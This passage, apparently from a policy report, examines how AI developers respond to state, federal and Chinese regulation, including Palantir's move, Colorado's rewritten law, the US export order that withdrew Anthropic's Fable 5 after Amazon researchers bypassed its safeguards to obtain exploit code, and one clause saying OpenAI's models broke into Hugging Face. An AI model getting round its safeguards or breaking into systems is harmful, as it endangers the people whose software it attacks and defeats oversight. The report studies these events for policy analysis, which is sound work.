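Other companies also made changes that applied in many places at once. Character.AI, a Californian company whose users talk to invented characters, announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. That was 16 days after Newsom signed SB 243, but the law did not require the change. The company was also defending lawsuits, the first from a mother in Florida, and two US senators had proposed a national ban on companion chatbots for minors the day before the announcement. Meta said in January 2026 that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters everywhere until it had built a new version.

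These decisions resemble the changes to teenagers' accounts that followed Britain's children's code, and the same pressure from parents elsewhere may have encouraged them. Lawsuits and news coverage probably did more than any bill to prompt the changes.

SB 1119 is less than three months old, so it is too early to see what it adds. It is most likely to help by protecting children who use products from OpenAI's less careful competitors, and through its audits, which would let outsiders check whether the promised protections work.

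Colorado will provide a comparison, since no leading chatbot developer has its headquarters there. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Vivek, 2026), a summary by the legislature's staff, describes HB 26-1263, a 2026 chatbot law that covers much of the same ground as SB 1119, including suicide prevention, sexual content, minors' data and tools for parents. If companies use the same version for teenagers in both states, the audits and parental alerts may reach Colorado too. If they withhold some protections there, California's market or its being their home state must be making a difference.

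### Palantir leaves Denver

The strongest candidate for a real departure is Palantir Technologies, which sells software that combines an organisation's data and, increasingly, lets AI models work with that data. Its customers include the US military and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. On 17 February 2026 it announced in a one-sentence post on X that it had moved its headquarters from Colorado to Miami. It had been Colorado's largest listed company, worth more than $300 billion.

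The free-market Independence Institute in Denver blamed Palantir's departure on Colorado's AI law, which Governor Jared Polis had signed in May 2024. *Palantir's sudden exit indicates trouble ahead for Colorado*, an opinion article in Complete Colorado by one of the institute's fellows, argues that Palantir "made no bones about what prompted the move". Its evidence is a statement in the company's annual report that Colorado had passed an AI law that "mirrors language and several provisions" of the EU's AI Act.

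The quotation is accurate, but Palantir's *Form 10-K* does not connect it to the move. It comes from a list of legal risks, which American companies include in annual reports partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits. The same paragraph mentions AI laws in California, Utah and Texas. Its harshest language is about the EU's AI Act, which Palantir expects to impose "onerous obligations", yet the company still sells in Europe.

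Palantir has not said why it moved, so any explanation has to be inferred from circumstances. Protests are a more likely reason than the AI law. Miami Herald's *Anti-ICE protests were a 'risk factor' for tech firm* reports that activists had demonstrated many times at the Denver headquarters over the previous year, most recently on 31 January, less than three weeks before the announcement. Palantir listed protests as a risk in both its previous and new annual reports, but the new one added that they might raise its costs. A 2021 Florida law raised penalties for some demonstrations that block traffic. One legal group counts three Florida statutes that restrict protest and none in Colorado.

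Palantir's earlier move, from Palo Alto to Denver in 2020, also followed protests over its work for ICE. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, had complained about the culture of Silicon Valley's "engineering elite". Neither California nor Colorado had a general AI law at the time, so Palantir had already moved its headquarters once for other reasons.

Its leaders also had ties to Miami. Peter Thiel, Palantir's co-founder and chairman, had announced a few weeks earlier that his investment firm was moving there. Florida has no personal income tax, while Colorado taxes income at a flat 4.4%, so an executive with a taxable income of $10 million would save $440,000 a year by becoming a Florida resident. Palantir itself would save much less, because Colorado taxes corporate profits based on where a company makes its sales. Karp's plans are harder to interpret. In December 2025, two months before the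 move, he bought a former monastery in the Colorado mountains for $120 million, according to The Colorado Sun.

A weaker version of the Independence Institute's argument may still be right, because an AI law could make Colorado seem less competitive even if nobody at Palantir calculated what compliance would cost. The head of Denver's chamber of commerce said that Palantir had come to Colorado for lower costs and a friendlier environment, and treated its departure as a sign that the state had become less competitive. But taxes, labour rules and housing costs could also create that impression, so this argument does not isolate the effect of the AI law.

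### What the move changed

Leaving Denver did not free Palantir from Colorado's law. The 2024 act covered anyone doing business in the state who developed or used high-risk AI systems, and it protected Colorado residents. A Florida company that sold software for screening Coloradans' job applications would have had the same duties as a Denver company.

Palantir also seems to have moved few people at first. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026) reports that the new address was in a shared office building in Aventura, north of Miami. The phone number on the front page of the annual report still had a Denver area code. Polis, who learned of the move from the announcement, thought that up to 600 people worked for Palantir in Colorado, directly or indirectly. The company had 4,429 employees at the end of 2025, about 3,200 of them in the United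 States. By Polis's estimate, Colorado had at most about a fifth of the American staff even before the move.

Palantir is incorporated in Delaware, and even when its registered head office was in Denver, most of its staff worked in neither state. If some of its employees remain in Colorado, the state's rules on AI in employment decisions can still apply to how Palantir treats them.

Colorado lost some prestige and perhaps some revenue. The Independence Institute's article estimates that Palantir's employees in the state paid between $1.8 million and almost $3 million a year in state income tax, assuming there were 250 to 400 of them. Colorado would lose that full amount only if all of them left.

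### Colorado rewrites its law

The timing is another reason to doubt that the AI law drove Palantir out. When the company left, the law had not taken effect, and its sponsors, the governor and the industry had been trying to revise it for almost two years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Polis signs the law with reservations. Its duties are to begin in February 2026 |
| May 2025 | Polis, the attorney general and members of Congress ask for a delay to January 2027 |
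| August 2025 | The legislature delays the duties to 30 June 2026 |
| December 2025 | President Trump criticises the law in an executive order |
| February 2026 | Palantir announces its move |
| April 2026 | xAI sues, the US Justice Department joins the case, and a judge pauses enforcement |
| May 2026 | The legislature replaces the law |
| January 2027 | The new duties begin |

Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment caused by an AI system. On 9 April 2026 xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to have the law declared unconstitutional. The Justice Department asked to join about two weeks later, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. All three parties then agreed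 to suspend the court's deadlines. On 27 April a magistrate judge ruled that Colorado could not penalise violations until at least 14 days after a decision on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

Four days after that ruling, legislators introduced a replacement, and Polis signed it on 14 May. One of its main sponsors, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had also sponsored the original. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out the new duties, which apply when software materially influences a decision about someone's job, housing, loan, insurance, education, health care or public benefits. Developers must give their customers documentation on the software's uses and limits. Companies that use the software must notify people, explain an unfavourable decision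 within 30 days, let them correct wrong data and offer a human review.

The act no longer imposes a duty of care or requires annual impact assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the act sets out how courts should divide fault between the developer and the company that used its software.

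Colorado weakened its law, as the objection to home regulation predicts, but pressure from companies based in the state was only a small part of the reason. xAI had its main offices in California. The federal government intervened for reasons of national policy, and Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original law. The state's own business groups also lobbied, but they would have had grounds to object even if Palantir had never moved there.

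Lobbying has continued over the detailed rules. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the national business federation, asks Colorado to wait at least 12 months after publishing its final rules before applying them, or to offer a grace period. The state's draft of October 2026 keeps the start date of 1 January 2027. Weiser's department has promised only that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objects that this promise does not bind future decisions.

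### Two studies of polluting companies

AI laws are too new for anyone to know how often they make companies move in the long run. Environmental economists have studied for decades how often factories move to avoid pollution rules.

Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) followed American multinational companies from 1966 to 1999. Under the Clean Air Act, if a county's air fails the national standard for a pollutant, factories there that emit it face stricter rules than identical factories in counties that meet the standard. Hanna could therefore compare companies with many plants in the failing counties to companies with few, while controlling for differences between companies and trends in each industry.

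The stricter rules led affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. Hanna did not find that the heavily regulated companies favoured developing countries, where environmental rules tend to be weakest. Regulation pushed some of their production abroad, but the companies remained American.

*Exporting Pollution* (2021), by Itzhak Ben-David and three co-authors, used data on the carbon dioxide that almost 2,000 large listed companies, headquartered in 48 countries, emitted at home and in every other country where they operated between 2008 and 2015. Companies based in countries with strict environmental policies did more of their polluting abroad, in countries with weaker policies. How strict the policies were at home explained this pattern better than how weak they were abroad.

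Even after some pollution had moved, the same companies, headquartered in countries with strict policies, emitted less carbon dioxide worldwide than companies from countries with lax ones. That supports the home claim, but the study cannot fully separate law from culture, because voters who want strict environmental laws may also be shareholders, managers and customers who want cleaner companies.

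Both studies concern rules that depend on where production happens. The closest equivalent in AI would be a rule placing auditors in Californian laboratories, which Newsom asked officials to consider in September 2026. If the pattern seen with pollution rules also holds for AI, such a rule would push some research to other states, but most would stay, and headquarters would move last.

### Lobbying at home and elsewhere

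Companies have lobbied far more often than they have moved. Testing whether they lobby harder against their home state's bills would require comparing how much the same company spends on similar bills in different places. American states and the EU do not require companies to report spending by bill in a way that allows this comparison. Companies' total lobbying budgets are the best available substitute, and Meta's are among the easiest to compare.

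| Government | Meta's reported lobbying | Residents | Spending per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | About $4.1 million, January to September 2025 | 39 million | 14 cents |
| United States (federal) | About $26 million in 2025 | 340 million | 8 cents |
| European Union | At least €10 million a year (about $12 million) | 450 million | 3 cents |

Meta spent more on lobbying in Washington and Brussels than in Sacramento, but more per resident in California. Revenue alone probably doesn't explain the difference from Europe, since Meta almost certainly earns much more there than in California. The figures are rough. They cover every subject, from privacy to taxes, and the California total includes about $3.1 million that Meta paid to the California Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for many industries. The European figure comes from Meta's own entry in a register whose rules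 differ from California's.

Election spending is similarly tilted toward California. Meta set aside $65 million for state elections in 2026, the *New York Times* reported that February. The money was for super PACs, political action committees that can raise unlimited money to support or attack candidates if they do not coordinate with the candidates' campaigns. About $20 million was for one that works only in California and $45 million for one that covers other states, or roughly 51 cents per Californian and 15 cents per person elsewhere in the country.

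Spending per resident is higher at home, as the objection would predict. But other states are more likely to copy bills from California than from any other state, so defeating a bill there may save a company from fighting similar ones elsewhere. That reason would also apply to a company based in Seattle. Executives also know their local politicians, and may find it easier to spend money well in their home state.

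Other spending has depended more on where AI bills are proposed than on where the companies are based. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, has backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic, based in San Francisco like OpenAI, has spent on the opposite side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation.

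Lawsuits give the cleanest comparison because court records show exactly which law a company is challenging. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to describe their training data. It then sued Colorado in April 2026 and Minnesota in July. The Minnesota case, described in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, concerns a ban on AI tools that produce realistic nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. In September, a judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited until days before it took effect, and the company has appealed. xAI challenged the Colorado and Minnesota laws despite having no special tie to either state.

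### The push to override the states

Industry groups have asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, either by passing a national law or by forbidding state ones, so that companies don't have to lobby in 50 state capitals. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill failed in December.

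On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found most burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order's effect depended on judges, Congress and how many states gave in.

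The Colorado case was its most visible early result. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* suggests that the case may begin an effort to override state laws through lawsuits, because attempts in Congress had failed. The federal government helped to remove a law it disliked, but Colorado replaced that law before any judge had decided whether it was constitutional, so the government had no ruling to use against other states.

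Most states did not back down. The Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president's warning. Illinois then passed its audit law, and California passed its new chatbot rules. Trump's order had asked for a national law that would leave states free to protect children, so chatbot laws were safer for states to pass than laws on discrimination or frontier models.

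The order did not distinguish between states that host developers and states that do not. It criticised Colorado's law by name, although California has far more of the industry. Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out Colorado's in July 2026. The state had repealed that law two months earlier.

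## US federal control over model releases

While the Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws, it began to control model releases itself. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models worldwide after a federal order, and OpenAI launched its next model to only about 20 companies, all approved by the government. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, meaning that developers in practice need permission to release a model, although no law requires it.

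### An order that ruled out licensing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models with advanced abilities to find or exploit weaknesses in software. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test. Developers could give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners.

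The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that Trump could not have imposed licensing through the order, because it relied on no statute that would allow it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different legal power, with which a developer had to comply.

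### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations that use it to defend against cyberattacks.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public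 models could find them too.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic disabled both models within hours.

The order targeted foreign nationals in any country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not cover American citizens or permanent residents, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company's older models stayed available.

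Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Geofencing would not have solved the problem, because the order applied by citizenship and covered a French student in Chicago but not an American tourist in Paris. The worldwide shutdown also resulted partly from the order taking effect immediately. With several months' notice, Anthropic might have built a nationality check and kept serving Americans.

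### Why the order reached users abroad

US export controls restrict what companies may send out of the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under a 2018 statute. They cover physical goods such as chips, and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

US export controls can also apply inside the country. If an American company gives controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in Texas who is not a US permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to Canada, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

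BIS normally publishes rules that apply to every exporter, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein calls the June letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

An export control binds the exporter, wherever its customers are. The order restricted an American company's dealings with foreigners but not its sales to Americans, so the government's power did not come from the size of the American market. This makes the case unusually useful for separating the influence of a developer's home country from that of the markets it sells to.

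Anthropic could not have avoided the order by leaving the US, either. Giving up its American customers would not have helped, because the order concerned foreign customers. Moving the models to a data centre abroad would have been an export that needed a licence, whereas moving from California to Texas needs none.

### What Anthropic changed

On 26 June, Commerce relaxed the order to let Mythos 5 return for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

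According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique Amazon had reported. The classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quickly report serious ways around those safeguards, and set aside computing power for government research. It had already worked with federal testers for nearly two years, so some of this extended existing practice.

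The classifier probably improved safety only slightly. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the code that exploited one of them. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary. But it also reports that the government's testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is surprising because the old ones had just led to a model's removal from the market.

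### A request to OpenAI

The government treated OpenAI more gently. Two White House offices asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said the government intervened because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos.

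OpenAI agreed and released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June, but said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July.

Officials described the government's role differently. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. But according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick had written that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

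Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its limits as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI had been discussing the release with the government since before the order to Anthropic, so fear of a similar letter was not its only reason to cooperate. But it had just seen Anthropic lose its best product in one evening. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route, according to S&P Global (2026). *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only".

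### Speed and reach compared

| Action | How quickly the company responded | Where the product changed |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Within hours | Worldwide |
| White House request to OpenAI, June 2026 | Before launch | Worldwide |
| Italy's order to OpenAI, March 2023 | Within about a day | Italy |
| Illinois lawsuit against Facebook, 2015 | About four years | Worldwide, though a federal settlement may explain it |
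| EU powers over general-purpose models, August 2026 | No restriction by early December 2026 | Nowhere so far |

Italy acted about as quickly as the US government, although OpenAI had no office in Italy. Any government that can issue an immediate order can act quickly, wherever the company is based.

The US government had wider reach over Anthropic than Italy had over OpenAI because it was the company's home government. OpenAI satisfied Italy by blocking users there and kept operating elsewhere. If the Italian authority had also demanded that OpenAI cut off users in Brazil, the company could have ignored that part. Anthropic's managers, staff and main assets are in the United States, where prosecutors could have enforced the threat in the letter.

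The federal actions were also shorter than most of the others. Both companies were selling their models to the general public again within three weeks, and the lasting change to Fable 5 was one filter.

### Could another government have done the same?

The EU is the most plausible candidate because its AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. Anthropic would probably have responded to such an order by blocking users in Europe, as OpenAI did in Italy.

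A European regulator might also have got Anthropic to build the new classifier. Once Anthropic had built it, using it everywhere would have been easy, though the extra refusals would have given the company a reason to use it only in Europe. The worldwide shutdown therefore depended on the US government's authority over a company based there, but the new classifier may not have.

Other governments would have less control over model releases through cloud services than the US government would. Fable 5 is available through Anthropic's platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all American companies. A country could order a data centre on its territory to stop running the model, but the company could serve the same users from another country.

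Foreign governments could put more pressure on American developers by restricting chip supplies, but the effect would be slow. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. If the Taiwanese or Dutch government cut off supplies, American developers would struggle to train later models, but models already running on installed chips would keep working. The United States could also retaliate.

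Other governments have more control over model releases if a leading laboratory is based on their territory. Britain, for example, has Google DeepMind's main base in London and its own export controls. But DeepMind's parent company could keep serving a finished model from American data centres, so a British order would probably have less effect than an American one.

Federal control also has limits. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Commerce could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on servers the company controlled, but the department could not recall a Chinese model that people had already downloaded.

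Using this power may also weaken it. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, warns that such restrictions could shift foreign sales to Chinese developers. A hospital in India that lost access to Fable 5 overnight has a reason to prefer a model that no foreign government can switch off. If enough customers abroad make that choice, US orders will affect fewer users.

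### A contested legal basis

Commerce's authority depends on whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into its model and receives an answer, but not the model's weights or source code. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which the industry has read to mean that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

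The choice of rule is also odd, because one of the two provisions that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick to explain this and to say whether he had judged other models by the same standard.

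The government has a reasonable reply. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible, because answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology. Commerce could also point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the distillation argument weak, because people can also reconstruct source code from finished software with enough effort, yet the rules on deemed exports do not cover finished software.

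Legion LegalTech, a customer that makes legal software and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order annulled, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A company can lose months of sales before winning such a case, so an order with a doubtful legal basis may be as effective as a legally sound one. The bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, would explicitly give the government the power to shut models down (DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026)).

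### Terms that nobody outside can read

The administration completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed at the White House, reports that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its own employees' access and keep detailed logs. The framework does not clearly define which models are advanced enough to qualify.

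The secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the government treats developers equally. It also matters to foreign regulators. Conner lists as an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and the EU wants access to the most capable models. If the US government can decide which foreign governments see a model early, it can weaken their regulation as well as regulate developers itself.

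Semafor offers a more forgiving explanation, that the government has little to hide because it has not yet worked out how to test these models. That may be true, but companies are already delaying releases in the meantime. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A home government can also use its power to make a developer less cautious. Early in 2026 Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

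On 27 February and 3 March, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. They ordered federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business.

The government had part of this power because it was a customer. It could also have refused to buy from a foreign developer and banned its contractors from dealing with one, so the designation is weaker evidence for a home effect than the export order. But the designation shows that a government's aims can differ from those of campaigners who want stricter rules, since here the government punished a company for insisting on limits.

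The courts have split over the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. The company brought two cases because the government had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she wrote of the government's evidence that "the record is slim". She found that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

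The other case went to a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April the court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued, describing the harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained" compared with the military's need to control its AI supply during a conflict (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was itself a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

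This history affects how to interpret the June export order. Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually opposes heavy regulation, said the administration's priority had apparently become "taking down Anthropic" (*Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)). According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, it was hard to tell whether officials were acting on safety concerns or trying to crush a company they disliked.

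The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that hostility to Anthropic was not the government's only motive, because OpenAI was on better terms with the administration and still had to delay its public launch. But OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order and a threat of prosecution. Sacks says Anthropic had already refused a request, which would explain the difference without a grudge. Outsiders cannot check this, because the government has published neither its evidence nor its criteria.

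Anthropic does not object to the government having power to block model releases. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. Export controls gave the government that power without those protections.

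## Chinese content rules and models used abroad

The US order against Fable 5 changed a product in other countries because officials wrote it to cover foreigners everywhere. China's main rules on AI content cover only services in mainland China, but they may still affect the answers people elsewhere get from a model. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba make the strongest models that anyone can download. A researcher in Ohio can run one on a university computer without sending anything to a Chinese server. If the model still avoids subjects that the Chinese government censors, the restriction affects users abroad even though no law there requires it.

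### Rules that stop at the border

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that harms the nation's image, incites separatism or undermines social stability. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an experiment published by CEIAS, a Slovak think tank that studies Asia.

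The measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. On paper, a Chinese company could release a model only to foreigners without following Article 4, while a foreign company that offered a chatbot to the Chinese public would have to follow it. The rules therefore depend on where a service is offered rather than where its developer is based, although most of the companies that register under them are based in China.

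*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation in force since November 2025, sets out how companies should test their models. It lists 31 types of risk, eight of which concern core socialist values. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. Each company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering every language its service supports, so a chatbot that works in English has to pass in English too. A second bank holds at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and a third holds at least 500 it should answer, including some on China's political system and history. CEIAS reports that a model may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions.

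The 90% requirement applies to what the model produces before other software processes it. A company therefore has to train the model to avoid forbidden answers and cannot pass by just adding a keyword filter.

DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and Baidu helped draft the standard, which builds on a technical document from February 2024. The standard's translators at Georgetown University think it is unclear how far officials can enforce its stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly.

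### How the models answer

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five non-Chinese models, repeating each up to 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The non-Chinese models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

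Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the non-Chinese models.

Comparing Chinese models with others doesn't show whether the Chinese ones are simply more cautious about politics. To test this, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, made the same requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity in different places, changing only the names of the cities and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of those set in a foreign democracy. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but sent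 a user with the same request in a Chinese city to official channels.

Four American models also refused 23% of requests when the setting was China and 0% when it was foreign. The Chinese measures don't require OpenAI, Anthropic or Google to do this. These companies may have trained their models to be careful with requests that could endanger the user, and some of the Chinese models' refusals could have the same cause. The gap between the two settings was still much larger for the Chinese models, at 62 percentage points compared with 23 for the American models.

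The restrictions also affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. CEIAS asked DeepSeek, Kimi, Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories. Kimi answered a question about how Australia sees the international order by starting with Australia and then praising the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party. The models answered questions about food or geography normally for every place except Taiwan, where they often began by insisting that it belongs to China.

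Political restrictions that reflect a developer's home country also appear in models from outside China. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) questioned 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures, in all six official languages of the United Nations. They found refusals or selective omissions across the models, mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience.

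### English and Chinese

The language a question is asked in often has a large effect on the answer. The table shows how often material about China replaced much or all of the answer in the CEIAS experiment, on the ten topics where this happened most.

| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

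The experiment had no American or European model for comparison, and it used Claude, an American competitor's model, to score the answers. It asked each question only once in each language. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a difference in the same direction using another method. According to its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025), an earlier version of Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

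Refusal rates differ less between languages. Pan and Xu found that most models refused somewhat more often in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models were less likely to refuse outright in Chinese and more likely to deflect, for instance by giving heavily qualified help. Deflections made up 23% of the political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. A test that counts only refusals would therefore miss much of what Chinese speakers outside China experience.

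### What a downloaded model carries

A company can restrict a chatbot with a filter on its own servers or by training the model itself. A filter affects only people who use the company's service. Training changes the model's weights, which every downloaded copy contains.

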